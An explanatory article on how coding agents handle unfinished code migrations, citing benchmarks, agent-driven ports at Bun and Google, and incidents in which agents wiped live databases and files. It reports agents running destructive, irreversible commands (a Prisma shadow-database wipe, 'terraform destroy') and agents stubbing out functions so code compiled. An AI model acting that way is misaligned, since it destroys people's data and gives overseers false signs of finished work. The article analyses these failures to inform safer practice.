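SWE-bench measures success with tests that fail before the fix and pass afterwards. Replacing the remaining calls to an old function often leaves the program's behavior unchanged, so there may be no such test. FeatureLoop similarly requires the checks for each new requirement to fail before the reference solution adds it. These rules favor visible bugs and new features over the cleanup that finishes a migration.

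The screening for SWE-bench Verified may remove more of the relevant tasks, because its reviewers rejected tasks with unclear descriptions or misleading tests. That makes scores fairer, but during an unfinished migration a request can be unclear because it doesn't specify which version to change. FeatureLoop also excluded tasks whose complete solution appeared in the project's later public history, so that agents could not have learned the answer. This would exclude a migration that the project went on to finish.

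Benchmark tasks also tend to be small. The reference patches in the study by Kim and colleagues changed an average of 1.4 files and 2.1 functions. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) chose 212 changes that each affected one function in one file, so none of them could require an agent to fix two live copies. They left out larger changes because they expected those to be too hard for language models.

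The Kubernetes comparison used bugs that developers were still working on, and one of the nine bugs already had a partial fix in the code. This suggests that unfinished work would appear more often if benchmarks drew on current development, though one case is very weak evidence. None of these studies counted the unfinished migrations in its repositories, so the effect of task selection is unknown. Benchmarks of library and API upgrades make migration the task, but an agent asked to migrate something already knows that there is an old version and a new one.

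## Do agents finish migrations or leave new leftovers?

Coding agents also create leftovers. An agent that writes its own date formatter instead of calling the existing one adds a duplicate, and an agent that upgrades a library in only four of five files leaves the migration unfinished. The next agent has to work out which version to follow. Yet teams have used agents to complete migrations that had been stalled for years.

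### Duplicates that build up from task to task

SWE-bench starts every task from a fresh copy of a repository, so it can't measure how an agent's code affects later work. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RepoReuse, a benchmark that does. It has 75 chains of five tasks, or turns, set in five mature Python libraries. In each turn, the agent has to write three new functions. It starts each turn in a new session with no memory of the last one, but its earlier code stays in the repository.

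Every turn has a reference solution that calls functions already in the library and, from the second turn on, functions from earlier turns. The request describes the required behavior without naming the library functions that would help, so the agent has to find them, but it does list the agent's own earlier functions, with a short description of each, and encourages the agent to reuse them.

The researchers ran four models in two agent programs, for a total of 3,000 turns:

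| Average over the eight combinations | First turn | Fifth turn |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant library functions that the agent read | 83.6% | 35.4% |
| Relevant library functions that it called | 65% | 61% |
| Relevant functions of its own that it called | 83.9% (second turn) | 69.1% |
| Chains with at least one duplicate so far | 13.8% | 50.8% |

A duplicate is a rewritten version of a function that the agent could have called. The researchers counted a duplicate when the new code didn't call the existing function but did call at least 80% of the functions that the existing function relies on. By the fifth turn, half of the chains contained a duplicate of a library function or of something the agent had written, but the share of tests passed barely changed.

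The drop in reading did less harm than it might seem, because agents went on calling library functions almost as often. Ma and colleagues suggest that they picked up the calls from their own earlier code. The last row is also less dramatic than it looks. A chain counts as duplicated from its first duplicate onward, so the figure can only rise. If each turn had the same 13.8% chance of adding a duplicate, the share after five turns would be:

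```
1 − (1 − 0.138)^5 = 0.52
```

That is very close to the observed 50.8%, so the agents may have added duplicates at a steady rate throughout the chain. Even at a steady rate, many copies would accumulate in a repository that agents worked on every day.

The agents rarely overlooked their own earlier functions. Every combination opened at least 98.9% of them, although the researchers counted a function as read if the agent saw even one line of it. To find out what would encourage reuse, they varied the information about earlier turns for one combination, Qwen3.7-plus in OpenCode:

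| What the request included | Own functions called | Chains with a duplicate by the fifth turn | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about earlier turns | 30.0% | 89.3% | 72.4% |
| A list of earlier functions, with encouragement to reuse them | 67.8% | 69.3% | 71.9% |
| The full source code of earlier turns | 29.2% | 94.7% | 70.2% |

The short list worked far better than the full source code, but only the list came with encouragement to reuse the functions, which may explain much of the difference. One drawback of the list was that the agent opened half as many files as it did with no information and called fewer of the library's own functions (50.5%, down from 58.9%).

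### What AI-written commits leave behind

RepoReuse uses artificial tasks, but Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, examined real commits. They studied about 302,600 commits with a record of an AI tool's involvement, from 6,299 GitHub repositories. They ran code checkers on each changed file before and after the commit and found 484,366 new problems, in about 9% of the commits. At least 70,000 of these were unused variables, arguments or imports, which are small pieces of dead code. Of the problems the researchers could trace, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the repository, and the share was almost the same for problems more than nine months old.

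The same commits also removed slightly more code smells (signs that code will be hard to maintain) than they added, 439,817 against 432,748, but they added more correctness and security problems than they fixed. The study didn't compare them with human commits, so it doesn't show that agents leave more debt than people do. Because the researchers checked each file individually, they would have missed a second implementation in another directory.

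*Faster Code, Deeper Debt?* (Ehsani, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) reviews 104 sources on technical debt from AI-assisted programming. It cites an analysis of 211 million lines of code from 2020 to 2024 by the company GitClear, in which copying and pasting overtook reuse for the first time. The timing fits the spread of AI tools, but the trend alone can't separate their effect from that of other changes in how companies write software.

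### Upgrades that stop partway

Upgrading a library is a small migration, because the project may have to change every place that uses the old interface. Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, built a benchmark of such upgrades, DepBench, from pull requests opened by bots that propose new library versions. They chose cases in which a person had also changed the project's own code. They then separated the version change, the code repair and the new tests, and ran them in four combinations:

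| State of the repository | Required result |
|---|---|
| Before the upgrade | Pass |
| New library version and new tests, without the repair | Fail |
| New library version, new tests and the repair | Pass |
| New tests and the repair, with the old library version | Fail |

The second check confirms that the upgrade breaks something, and the fourth excludes tasks that an agent could pass without upgrading. Only 203 of 4,660 candidates made it into the benchmark. The agent received the old repository and an instruction to upgrade, but not the repair or the new tests.

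The best of ten combinations of model and agent program, GPT-5.5 in GitHub's Copilot CLI, completed 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%). No combination completed any of the hardest 65 tasks. Language models labeled the 1,262 failed runs, most often as incomplete migrations (36.5%). This share is approximate because the labels overlap and the two main labelers agreed only moderately.

In some of these runs, the agent fixed the first compiler error it saw and left other code on the old interface. In others, it replaced a removed function but missed a wrapper (a function that passes calls on to the library), a mock (a stand-in for the library in tests) or a second caller. One project had to upgrade its GitLab client, which had changed identifiers from `int` to `int64`, an integer type that is always 64 bits. Two agents updated the wrapper but left a helper function that converted the identifiers back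 to `int`, so the new tests, which expected `int64` throughout, failed.

Two agents working on the database ArcadeDB made a different mistake. The new version of its query engine raises an error when a sum exceeds the largest long integer, but both agents added or changed code to preserve the old behavior. A test caught the mistake. Without that test, their code could have stayed for years as a leftover from the old version.

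Agents can miss something even when they are careful at each step. If an agent updates each place correctly 98% of the time and its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing a migration with 50 places to update is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

A final search for the old interface can catch some of these omissions. Luo and colleagues wrote short instructions telling agents to read the migration notes, search for affected code and search again for old usages at the end. With these instructions, Copilot CLI completed 115 tasks, up from 100, and Codex completed 105, up from 99. Codex's gain is small enough that it could easily be chance.

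### Installing the new and removing the old

A migration can also be incomplete because the old code is still there after the new code works. Zhang, Liu and Gao (2026), in *GhostAPI-V*, illustrate this with Flask, a Python framework for web applications. Flask once let programs customize their JSON output (a common text format for data) through an encoder hook, and later replaced the hook with a provider object. In simplified form, the change looks like this:

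```python
# Before
app.json_encoder = ShopEncoder

# Half-finished
app.json = ShopProvider(app)
app.json_encoder = ShopEncoder

# Finished
app.json = ShopProvider(app)
```

The half-finished version can still run, because Python lets a program set an attribute that nothing reads. The last line then has no effect, though it looks like a working setting. An agent can also remove the hook without installing the provider, which loses the custom format.

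The researchers collected 48 migrations of internal interfaces from eight Python projects. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with gpt-5.6-sol each attempted every migration twice, for 192 first attempts. The agents then revised each attempt five separate times, with different feedback:

| Feedback | Attempts that passed the hidden tests |
|---|---|
| First attempt, before any feedback | 37.5% |
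| Only a request to correct the patch | 52.1% |
| Results of failed tests | 58.3% |
| Failed tests and the interface's old and new source | 62.5% |
| The same, plus a list of missing new usages | 67.7% |
| The same, plus a list of remaining old usages | 77.1% |

Adding the two lists to the tests and source code raised success by 14.6 percentage points. The list of old usages accounted for 9.4 of those points, but one of the two statistical analyses was consistent with it having no effect. People wrote and checked the requirements behind the lists, and the researchers didn't measure how long this took. The agents couldn't run code themselves, so the 37.5% probably understates what they would achieve in normal use.

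A program produced the lists by searching for particular text, so they are useful as hints but poor as a final test. The search accepted all 48 broken solutions that the researchers had written to contain the right words, and it rejected 32 of 48 correct solutions that were worded differently. Behavioral tests can miss leftover code, because an unused hook may not affect any result. Nine of the 72 first attempts that passed the hidden tests failed the text search. Some may have kept old code, while others may only have used different wording.

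### Large migrations that agents completed

The best-documented success is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator used Claude to translate 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days. The translation cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so this is an insider's account. Willison (2026) independently found the names of 563 Rust source files in his copy of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

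Sumner chose to translate all of Bun at once because moving gradually adds temporary code that somebody has to remember to delete. He and Claude first wrote a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust, then tried it on three files. Up to 64 agents at a time translated the other files, then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors and finally the failing tests. Two other agents reviewed each change only to find faults. Bun's tests, which contain more than a million checks, are in TypeScript, so they worked for both versions. Sumner merged the port once all the tests passed on six platforms, and he checked that the agents hadn't skipped any.

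The port still produced some leftovers. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, agents replaced some functions with empty stubs until he changed the instructions. Nobody replaced one temporary value before the merge, although a comment marked it for replacement in "Phase B". That value cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects exceeded. This was one of 19 known regressions, all of which the team has fixed.

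Google has used language models on migrations that had stalled for several years. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa et al., 2025) describes old tests that used the JUnit3 library and tended to multiply because developers copied them. In three months, Google converted 5,359 files to JUnit4, and about 87% of the AI-written code was committed unchanged. In another project, which widened identifiers from 32 to 64 bits, engineers estimated that the model halved the total time, although they usually had to undo some of its changes. *Migrating Code At Scale With LLMs At Google* (Ziftci, Kim and Nikolov, 2025) reports a similar time saving over 39 migrations, in which the model generated 74% of the code changes.

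These were closely managed pipelines, not agents working alone. Other software found most of the places to change, the model wrote the edits, tests ran automatically, and people reviewed the results. Google was still replacing Joda, an old library for handling time, when Nikolov and colleagues wrote their report. It had to add conversion functions wherever migrated code met code that still used Joda, so the migration itself was creating temporary leftovers.

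A faster migration may still be incomplete. *Pioneering AI-assisted code migration* (Rogers and Ranganathan, 2026) reports that AI made Google's move from TensorFlow to JAX, both machine learning frameworks, six times faster. But a Google paper from two months earlier, *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (2026), says that thousands of models still had to move.

### A port that lost its side branches

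*Legacy System Modernization with Coding Agents* (Alves, Politowski and Montandon, 2026) reports less success with software for managing shopping malls. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, translated 12 features from Visual Basic 6 to C#. It had the old source code and written instructions, but only one session per feature and no human feedback. The paper doesn't describe any tests that Claude Code could run against both versions.

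One of the researchers, who maintains the old system, had listed 331 business rules and database operations in the 12 features. The new code reproduced 70% of them overall, but the share fell from 92% in simple features to 81% in medium ones and 47% in the two most complex. Of the 100 it failed to reproduce, 42 were in neighboring parts of a feature, such as reports, data imports and email notifications, that the agent never translated. Only six were missing because the agent had translated code wrongly.

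In one feature, the agent wrote a check that no two mobile devices shared an identification number, but the code that creates and updates devices never called it. A search of the new system would find the rule, even though it has no effect. The whole experiment cost about $50, so a team could afford many more attempts, but they would need a way to find what was missing.

### What the completed migrations had in common

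In Bun's migration, every Zig file needed a Rust counterpart, and in Google's JUnit project, every JUnit3 test had to become a JUnit4 test. Both teams could therefore list the remaining work and keep going until nothing was left. A feature request includes no such list, which may be why the agents in RepoReuse passed their tests while duplicates accumulated.

Both teams also had existing tests that could reveal mistakes in the new version. Salesforce used a related method to move 57,000 tests to a new framework. Patnaik, Mungamuri and Bhandari describe running the old and new tests side by side and passing difficult cases to people. They say the work took nine months rather than the estimated six years.

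One study offers some support for this kind of checking. *T2J-BENCH* (2026) tested agents on 63 conversions of whole repositories from PyTorch to JAX. One agent program scored 0.649 out of 1, which rose to 0.723 when it could run the original code and compare the results with its own. That was the highest score in the study, but still far below the 0.980 scored by the reference solutions.

Supervision is harder to separate from the other advantages. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the agents' output and changing their instructions when they took shortcuts, and Google's engineers reviewed every change. The Visual Basic project had neither that supervision nor a comparable set of tests, and its agent used an older model than Bun's. Companies are also more likely to publish their successes than the migrations they abandoned. The evidence therefore can't show how much each condition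 matters, but it gives a team good reason to make finishing a migration a separate project, since agents busy with other requests are unlikely to finish it along the way.

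## How can a stale record of a live system lead an agent to destroy data?

When an agent edits the wrong file, the team can usually restore it from version control, which doesn't store the rows of a live database. In two incidents in 2026, an agent deleted live data while working with outdated or missing records.

### Three records of one schema

A project that uses a migration tool usually records its database schema in three places. With Prisma, the first is the schema file, `schema.prisma`, which lists the tables and columns the application expects. The second is the migration folder, `prisma/migrations`. The third is the live database, which contains the tables themselves and a history table, `_prisma_migrations`, that lists the migrations that have run.

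Prisma's *Mental model* calls the schema file the "source of truth", and Prisma's *Migration histories* uses the same phrase for the migration folder, though only for the history of the design. The two agree in the ordinary workflow. A developer edits the schema file and runs `prisma migrate dev`, which writes a matching migration, runs it on a development database and records it in that database's history table. Later, `prisma migrate deploy` runs the same migration on the live database.

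The records drift apart when somebody changes one of them alone. The command `prisma db push` changes a database to match the schema file but writes no migration. Prisma offers it for quick prototypes, and a project that keeps using it ends up with a folder that lacks all the newer tables. A change that someone makes by hand in a hosting company's web console reaches only the live database. Here is how that might go in an invented recipe website:

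| Event | Schema file | Migration folder | Live database |
|---|---|---|---|
| The project starts with one migration | `Recipe`, `User` | `Recipe`, `User` | `Recipe`, `User` |
| A developer adds comments with `db push` | `Recipe`, `User`, `Comment` | `Recipe`, `User` | `Recipe`, `User`, `Comment` |
| A colleague adds a log table by hand | `Recipe`, `User`, `Comment` | `Recipe`, `User` | `Recipe`, `User`, `Comment`, `AuditLog` |

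The website works throughout, so nobody has a reason to notice. What happens next depends on which command somebody runs, because each one reads different records:

| Command | What it compares | Result for the recipe website |
|---|---|---|
| `migrate deploy` | The folder and the history table | It finds no new migration to run, and the mismatch remains |
| `db push` | The schema file and the live database | It proposes to delete `AuditLog`, which the schema file lacks |
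| `migrate dev` | All three records | It reports drift and, in older versions, offers to delete and rebuild the database |
| `migrate diff` | Any two that the user names | It prints the differences |

The history table stores a checksum for each migration, a short code computed from the file's text, so Prisma can detect that someone has edited or deleted a migration after it ran. This doesn't help with `Comment`, because nobody wrote a migration for it and the table has no checksum to check.

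An agent told to repair this schema must therefore choose among four commands, two of which can delete data even when they work as documented. Printing the differences looks like the cautious choice.

### What a shadow database does

To compare the migration folder with anything else, Prisma has to work out which schema the folder produces, so it runs all the migrations on an empty database and looks at the result. The disposable database that it uses for this is the shadow database. Prisma's *About the shadow database* describes the process, which has roughly five steps:

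1. Create an empty database, or wipe the one whose address the user has supplied.
2. Run every migration in the folder, in order.
3. Read the structure of the resulting tables.
4. Compare that structure with the other record.
5. Delete the shadow database, if Prisma created it in the first step.

On a developer's own computer, Prisma usually creates the shadow database itself, and the developer may never learn that it exists. Some hosting companies don't let programs create databases. Their customers have to set up a second database by hand and give Prisma its address, for example in a command like this:

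```
prisma migrate diff \
  --from-migrations recipes/prisma/migrations \
  --to-schema-datamodel recipes/prisma/schema.prisma \
  --shadow-database-url "<address of a disposable database>"
```

Prisma wipes a second database, called the shadow database, at the start of every run without asking, according to *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026), an article on Prisma's own blog. If someone enters the live database's address as the shadow database's address, Prisma wipes the live database. Prisma's documentation warns that using one address for both could delete all the data.

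On the recipe website, the first step would remove all four tables. The second would rebuild `Recipe` and `User`, with no rows in them, and the other two tables would be gone. In general, provided that every migration runs:

```
tables afterwards = tables that the folder creates (all empty)
tables that vanish = tables before − tables afterwards
```

A complete and current folder would restore all four tables, but without the recipes, users or comments, because migrations normally contain structure and not the data users have entered. The stale folder makes the damage worse, but the wipe would happen even if the folder were current.

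The command's name gives little warning of this, because a "diff" in most programming tools compares things without changing anything. Prisma needs the shadow database only when it compares the migration folder with something else, not when it compares the live database with the schema file.

### Prisma and Supabase, July 2026

On 28 July 2026, an agent made this mistake with the database of a live website, one developer's personal project, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026). The company Supabase hosted the database.

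A Russian news report by Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, gives more detail. The developer was reworking the site's comparison pages and connected Claude Opus 5, running in a mode called Ultracode, directly to the live database. The agent had permission to explore the repository, run commands and fix problems with the schema and the content. It wrote temporary TypeScript files, ran several Prisma commands, and then ran `prisma migrate diff` with the live database's address set as the shadow database. Prisma wiped the database and began to rebuild it from an outdated migration folder.

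A few minutes later, after routine progress messages, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then told the developer that the database was destroyed and took the blame. The whole session lasted about ten minutes.

The reset affected all 22 tables. The site lost nearly 130 entries about software tools, 21 comparison configurations, and its users, reviews and likes. Two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, disappeared because the folder had no migrations for them. The other 20 presumably came back empty. The developer recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources, but reconstructing the site took unplanned time.

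The public accounts don't explain why the agent chose that address. Prisma requires a shadow database for this comparison, and on a hosted service somebody has to create one by hand. If the agent skipped that step, it may have had no other database address to enter.

The role of the stale folder is also uncertain. It explains the two missing tables, but not the loss of the rows. The agent may have run the command because the folder was stale, since Prisma recommends `migrate diff` for repairing drift and the agent's job included schema problems. If so, a current folder might have prevented the incident, because there would have been no drift to repair. This is a guess, as the accounts don't give the agent's reason for running the command.

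This account comes from a single developer's pseudonymous Reddit post. The AI Incident Database lists two other reports, but both are write-ups on company websites, and one dates the event to early August, after Antipov's article appeared. Still, the damage, including the two missing tables, is consistent with Prisma's documentation of the shadow database. According to Prisma's *diff*, version 7 removed the `--shadow-database-url` option, so the project was probably using an older version.

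### The same mistake on Railway's forum

Customers of Railway, another hosting company, reported the same mistake on its support forum in the weeks before. Their reports show that the outcome depends heavily on the migration folder.

In the simplest case, yousefnijim (2026, *Production PostgreSQL data wiped*) entered a live database's address as the shadow database on 17 July. Afterwards all 37 tables still existed with the correct structure, and all 44 migrations showed as applied, but every table was empty. The migration folder was evidently complete here. Only a row count revealed the loss, since checking the schema or the migration history would have found nothing wrong.

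In May, *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command* (bushmasterhtps, 2026) described a migrations folder in much worse condition. After the command, only the history table was left. When the team ran `migrate deploy` to rebuild the database, it stopped with an error at a migration from December 2024 that adds an index to the `Task` table, which did not exist. The history table contained only that failed migration, so it was probably the first in the folder, with no earlier migration to create the table. If so, the folder could never have rebuilt the database from nothing. Nobody would have noticed while the database was running, because it already had the table. The team rebuilt the schema and got the application working again, but about nine months of records were gone.

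Two others ended up with no tables. In *Production Data Loss*, yura250292 (2026) had one backup, which was empty because it was created after the wipe. In *Production database dropped by shadow-database-url mistake*, azarapersi had a healthy database with 66 applied migrations before running the command. Neither report explains why the migrations didn't rebuild any tables.

Railway told all four that it doesn't restore data after user actions, and that they could turn on backups for the future. The damage from the same wrong address therefore ranged from an unplanned rebuild for the developer on Supabase to permanent loss for these customers, depending mainly on whether anyone had copied the data beforehand.

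None of the four forum posts mentions an agent. azarapersi writes "I ran", while two of the others use phrases such as "was accidentally run", so it's unclear who or what typed the command. At least some of these users probably made the mistake themselves. We can't tell from forum posts whether agents make it more often than people, because nobody has counted how many times either has run the command safely.

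A fifth customer, qavaeat (2026), lost data in a related way after running `migrate dev`, a command for development databases, on a live database (*Data lost*). The command finished without an error, but the tables were empty. The user thinks Prisma found drift between the migrations and the live database and then reset the database. If so, the drift contributed directly to the loss, whereas in the shadow database cases the wipe comes before any comparison.

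### How Terraform uses its state file

Terraform can also delete a live system when it works from the wrong record. It uses the state file to match each entry in its configuration files to a real object. For example, the configuration may describe a server called `foo`, and the state file records that `foo` is object `i-abcd1234` at Amazon Web Services (AWS).

Terraform keeps a state file partly because it can't always identify the objects it manages by looking at the cloud account directly. HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform, explains in *Purpose of Terraform State* that early prototypes tagged each object, but this failed because some cloud providers don't support tags and others support them only for certain objects. The state file also preserves the order in which Terraform has to delete objects, because Terraform can't work out that order once someone has removed them from the configuration.

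Before it plans a change, Terraform normally updates its information about the objects listed in the state file. It doesn't search the account for objects that the file leaves out. In simplified form, its decisions are:

```
plan:     create whatever is in the configuration but not in the state file
          delete whatever is in the state file but not in the configuration
destroy:  delete everything in the state file
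```

If the state file is missing, Terraform starts with an empty one and plans to create the entire system again alongside the one already running. By default, the state is stored in a file called `terraform.tfstate` on the computer that runs Terraform, and HashiCorp's *State* warns that losing this file means losing the state. This can happen when someone moves to a new laptop and forgets to copy the file.

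### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev did forget. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free programming courses, and described the incident under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*.

He was moving a different website, AI Shipping Labs, to AWS. He planned to migrate gradually, running the old and new versions side by side until he switched the main address. He already had a Terraform configuration for the DataTalks.Club course platform and decided to add the new site to it, which would save him perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate, but he overruled it.

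At about 10 p.m. on 26 February, Grigorev let the agent run `terraform plan` and `terraform apply` on his new computer. The state file was still on the old one, so Terraform began to create resources that already existed. Grigorev noticed the long list of resources and asked the agent about it. The agent replied that Terraform had no record of any existing resources. He cancelled the command, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

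Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates with AWS's command-line tool and delete only those. While it worked, he fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer, with the state file inside, and pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive, and Grigorev didn't notice that the old state file had replaced the current one.

The agent then reported that it couldn't finish the deletion that way and would run `terraform destroy`, which it called "cleaner and simpler". This seemed sensible to Grigorev, since Terraform had created the duplicates and so could remove them. But the state file in place now listed the course platform instead of the duplicates, so Terraform deleted the platform's database, private network, load balancers and servers. The command ran with automatic approval, so Terraform didn't wait for confirmation.

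The two state files had opposite uses:

| | File from the old computer | File on the new computer |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Older | Created that evening |
| What it listed | The live course platform | The duplicates |
| With `terraform plan` | Terraform would have recognized the platform | Terraform planned to create the platform again |
| With `terraform destroy` | Terraform deleted the platform | Terraform would have deleted the duplicates |

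No rule based on file dates would have worked all evening. Choosing the newer file would have made the final command safe, but relying on the newer, empty record had created the duplicates. The older file described the live platform correctly, so it wasn't stale in the usual sense. It was the right record for planning a change to the platform, but not for removing the duplicates.

Terraform has a check that could have caught the replacement. Each state file has a lineage, which is an identifier assigned when Terraform first creates it, and a serial number that rises with each change. HashiCorp's *State Storage and Locking* says that Terraform refuses to write one state over another if their lineages differ or if the existing state has the higher serial number. HashiCorp's *terraform state push command* says that the same checks apply to local files. The new computer had started without the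 old file, so the lineages presumably differed, and `terraform state push` would have refused the replacement unless someone forced it. But only that command runs these checks, so unpacking an archive overwrites the file without them.

Grigorev found that the database's automatic snapshots were gone too. The platform held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. He paid for a higher level of AWS support, which added about 10% to his bill, and the support staff found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his own account. They restored it exactly 24 hours after the deletion. He had already begun to think about how to reconstruct the lost work for the course then in progress, but the loss would have been permanent for older courses.

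This account comes from the person who made the decisions, and he had little reason to exaggerate his mistakes. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026), an article in *Fortune*, includes comments from the same person but doesn't appear to have a separate source for the events.

### Mistaken directories

Agents have also mixed up live files with disposable ones when no database or state file was involved. Two cases from 2026 again each come from a single Reddit user.

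In September, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. The developer later deleted the post. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* adds that the agent was rebuilding a test environment for software that analyzes stock options. The environment contained junctions, a Windows feature that makes a folder stored in one place appear in another. The agent treated them as ordinary folders, so its deletion continued through them into the live files. It also damaged the project's Git repository, making the file history unrecoverable, and there was apparently no other copy of the repository.

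The other user had asked Claude Opus 5 for a backup. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent was using a Unix-style command line on Windows, where the folder `C:\Users\` appears as `/c/Users/`. It seems to have concluded from the unfamiliar path that it had put the backup in the wrong place. It then deleted the supposed backup, which was actually the user's entire profile folder.

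In both cases, the records were up to date. The junctions and the path were correct, but the agent misread them. The two cases are useful for judging the other incidents because they show that an agent can mistake live data for a disposable copy even when no artifact is stale.

### Agent, permissions, tool or record?

Accounts of these incidents differ on the cause. The agent in the Supabase case blamed itself, and Grigorev blamed himself. Antipov puts much of the blame on the access the developer had granted, and Madden describes such losses as failures of the tools.

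Amazon has faced a similar argument over whether to blame AI or the user. Nolan reports that internal Amazon documents seen by CNBC and the *Financial Times* originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of outages, and that someone removed the reference before staff met to discuss the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a user error that its systems had allowed to spread. "AI error" and "user error" can both describe the same event when a person gives an agent access and the agent runs the command.

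The evidence that the agents were at fault is fairly strong. Opus 5 supplied a live address for an option whose name includes the word "shadow". At DataTalks.Club, the agent had instructions to delete only the duplicates and use the archive for comparison. Instead, it overwrote the state file, then chose a command that deletes everything listed in it. In both cases, reading a list of tables or resources first would have revealed the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that acting on an unverified assumption was the most common decisive error in failed runs, and this was a destructive example of that error. The self-accusation adds little to this evidence, because an agent that has just found an empty database can apologize without any special knowledge of why it chose the command.

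The mistakes did so much damage because the agents had permission to change live databases. Without that permission, an agent that enters the wrong address gets at worst an error message. An agent may have this permission without anyone having decided to grant it. The company Wisp investigated a deletion of its own in *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* and found that an agent had picked up the live database's address from a settings file in its working directory. Without that file, the same Prisma command would have run on a local database and done no damage. But limiting the agent's access wouldn't stop people from making the same mistake, as the azarapersi report shows.

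That is the best evidence for blaming the tools. Within a few months, several users entered a live address in the same field, apparently in many cases without an agent, and a tool that wipes the database at whatever address it receives gives them no chance to correct the mistake. Madden adds that some error messages name the option that turns off a protection. He cites an agent that was asked about one field in a schema and dropped 87 tables, because its settings pointed to the live database and the tool never checked. Madden was promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database, so he had a commercial reason to criticize the old design, but he was also admitting a flaw in his own company's product, which makes the criticism more credible.

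Railway reached a similar conclusion after an agent deleted another customer's database. Tyson reports in Tom's Hardware that the company recovered the data and said agents should use interfaces designed for them, not a general-purpose one they reach with a password from a settings file.

One way to compare the diagnoses is to change one factor at a time and ask what would probably have happened:

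| Change | Supabase incident | DataTalks.Club incident |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checks its target first | No data lost | No data lost |
| The agent can't delete anything live | No data lost | No data lost |
| The tool or host refuses to delete a database in use | No data lost | The database survives, but perhaps not the servers |
| All records are complete and in place | All rows lost, but all 22 tables return empty | No duplicates, so no cleanup |

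Any of the first three changes would probably have saved the data in both incidents, so the three diagnoses are compatible. The changes differ in how much they depend on the agent's judgment. The agent has to think of running a check, but a limit on its access works even when the agent is mistaken.

Stale or missing records explain less of the Supabase loss than the headlines about an outdated folder might suggest, but they explain more of the loss at DataTalks.Club. If Grigorev had copied his state file to the new computer, the agent would have had no duplicates to remove. But once the duplicates existed, restoring the accurate file put the platform in danger. An agent in that position needs to know whether the record is correct, which objects it covers, and whether those are the objects it is supposed to delete.

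## How can an agent tell which copy is authoritative?

When an agent finds two versions of something, asking which is authoritative can mean asking which one runs now, which one new code should follow, or who may decide between them. During a migration, these questions often have different answers.

Suppose a team is changing how its web API writes dates, from `03/04/2026`, which can mean 3 April or March 4, to `2026-04-03`. The API has 12 handlers, the functions that each answer one kind of request. The team has converted the five invoice handlers but not the seven booking handlers.

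| Question | Answer | A task that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| What runs now? | Both formats, depending on the handler | Fix a program that misreads booking dates |
| What should new code follow? | The new format | Add a handler |
| Who may decide? | The API team, because other companies' programs read these dates | Convert an existing handler |

An agent can apply accurate evidence to the wrong question. At DataTalks.Club, for example, the state file needed to change the platform was the wrong one to use for removing the duplicates.

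### Why neither the code nor the document can always win

One simple rule is to trust the code over the document, and another is to trust the document over the code. Trusting the code doesn't settle which format to use here, because the code contains both. We assume that the agent copies the handlers closest to its task, as the agents tested by Zhu and colleagues usually did.

In both cases, the team wants the agent to return dates in the new format, YYYY-MM-DD. In the first, the agent has to add an invoice handler, and the project's `API.md` was written before the migration and contains the line "Return dates as DD/MM/YYYY". In the second, the agent has to add a booking handler, and the team has updated the line to "New handlers return dates as YYYY-MM-DD, even where existing ones do not".

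| Rule | Outdated document, new invoice handler | Current document, new booking handler |
|---|---|---|
| "The document wins" | Old format, wrong | New format, right |
| "The code wins" | New format, right | Old format, wrong |

If the agent has to add a booking handler while the document is outdated, both rules give the wrong format.

The sentence that Xu and Wu added to the instruction file is a "code wins" rule, which they tested only with outdated documents. They also distinguish rules, such as "Run the tests before you commit", which an agent should follow, from descriptions, such as "We use print for progress messages", which an agent can check against the code. This distinction is useful whether or not the document is outdated, and they suggest that model makers train models to check descriptions this way.

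Many descriptions look like commands, which makes the two hard to tell apart. "Return dates as DD/MM/YYYY" might record how the invoice handlers worked when somebody wrote the line, or it might be a decision that still applies. An agent can look up the line's date in the version history. If the handlers changed format after that date, the line is probably an outdated description.

### Where to look for evidence

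Several kinds of evidence are available to an agent with access to the repository and, in some cases, the running system:

| Evidence | How the agent gets it | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callers and build files | Trace calls from the places where the program starts, and read the build configuration | A path leads to this code | Indirect calls are easy to miss |
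| Logs and coverage | Search production logs, or run the program with a tool that records executed lines | This code ran during that period | Code that runs once a year looks dead |
| Commit history | `git log` and `git blame` | Which pattern is spreading, and since when | A pattern can spread through copying |
| Deprecation marks | Read the code and the changelog | Maintainers want people to stop using it | It may still run, or have no replacement |
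| Ownership files | Read a file such as `CODEOWNERS` | Whom to ask | The team may no longer exist |
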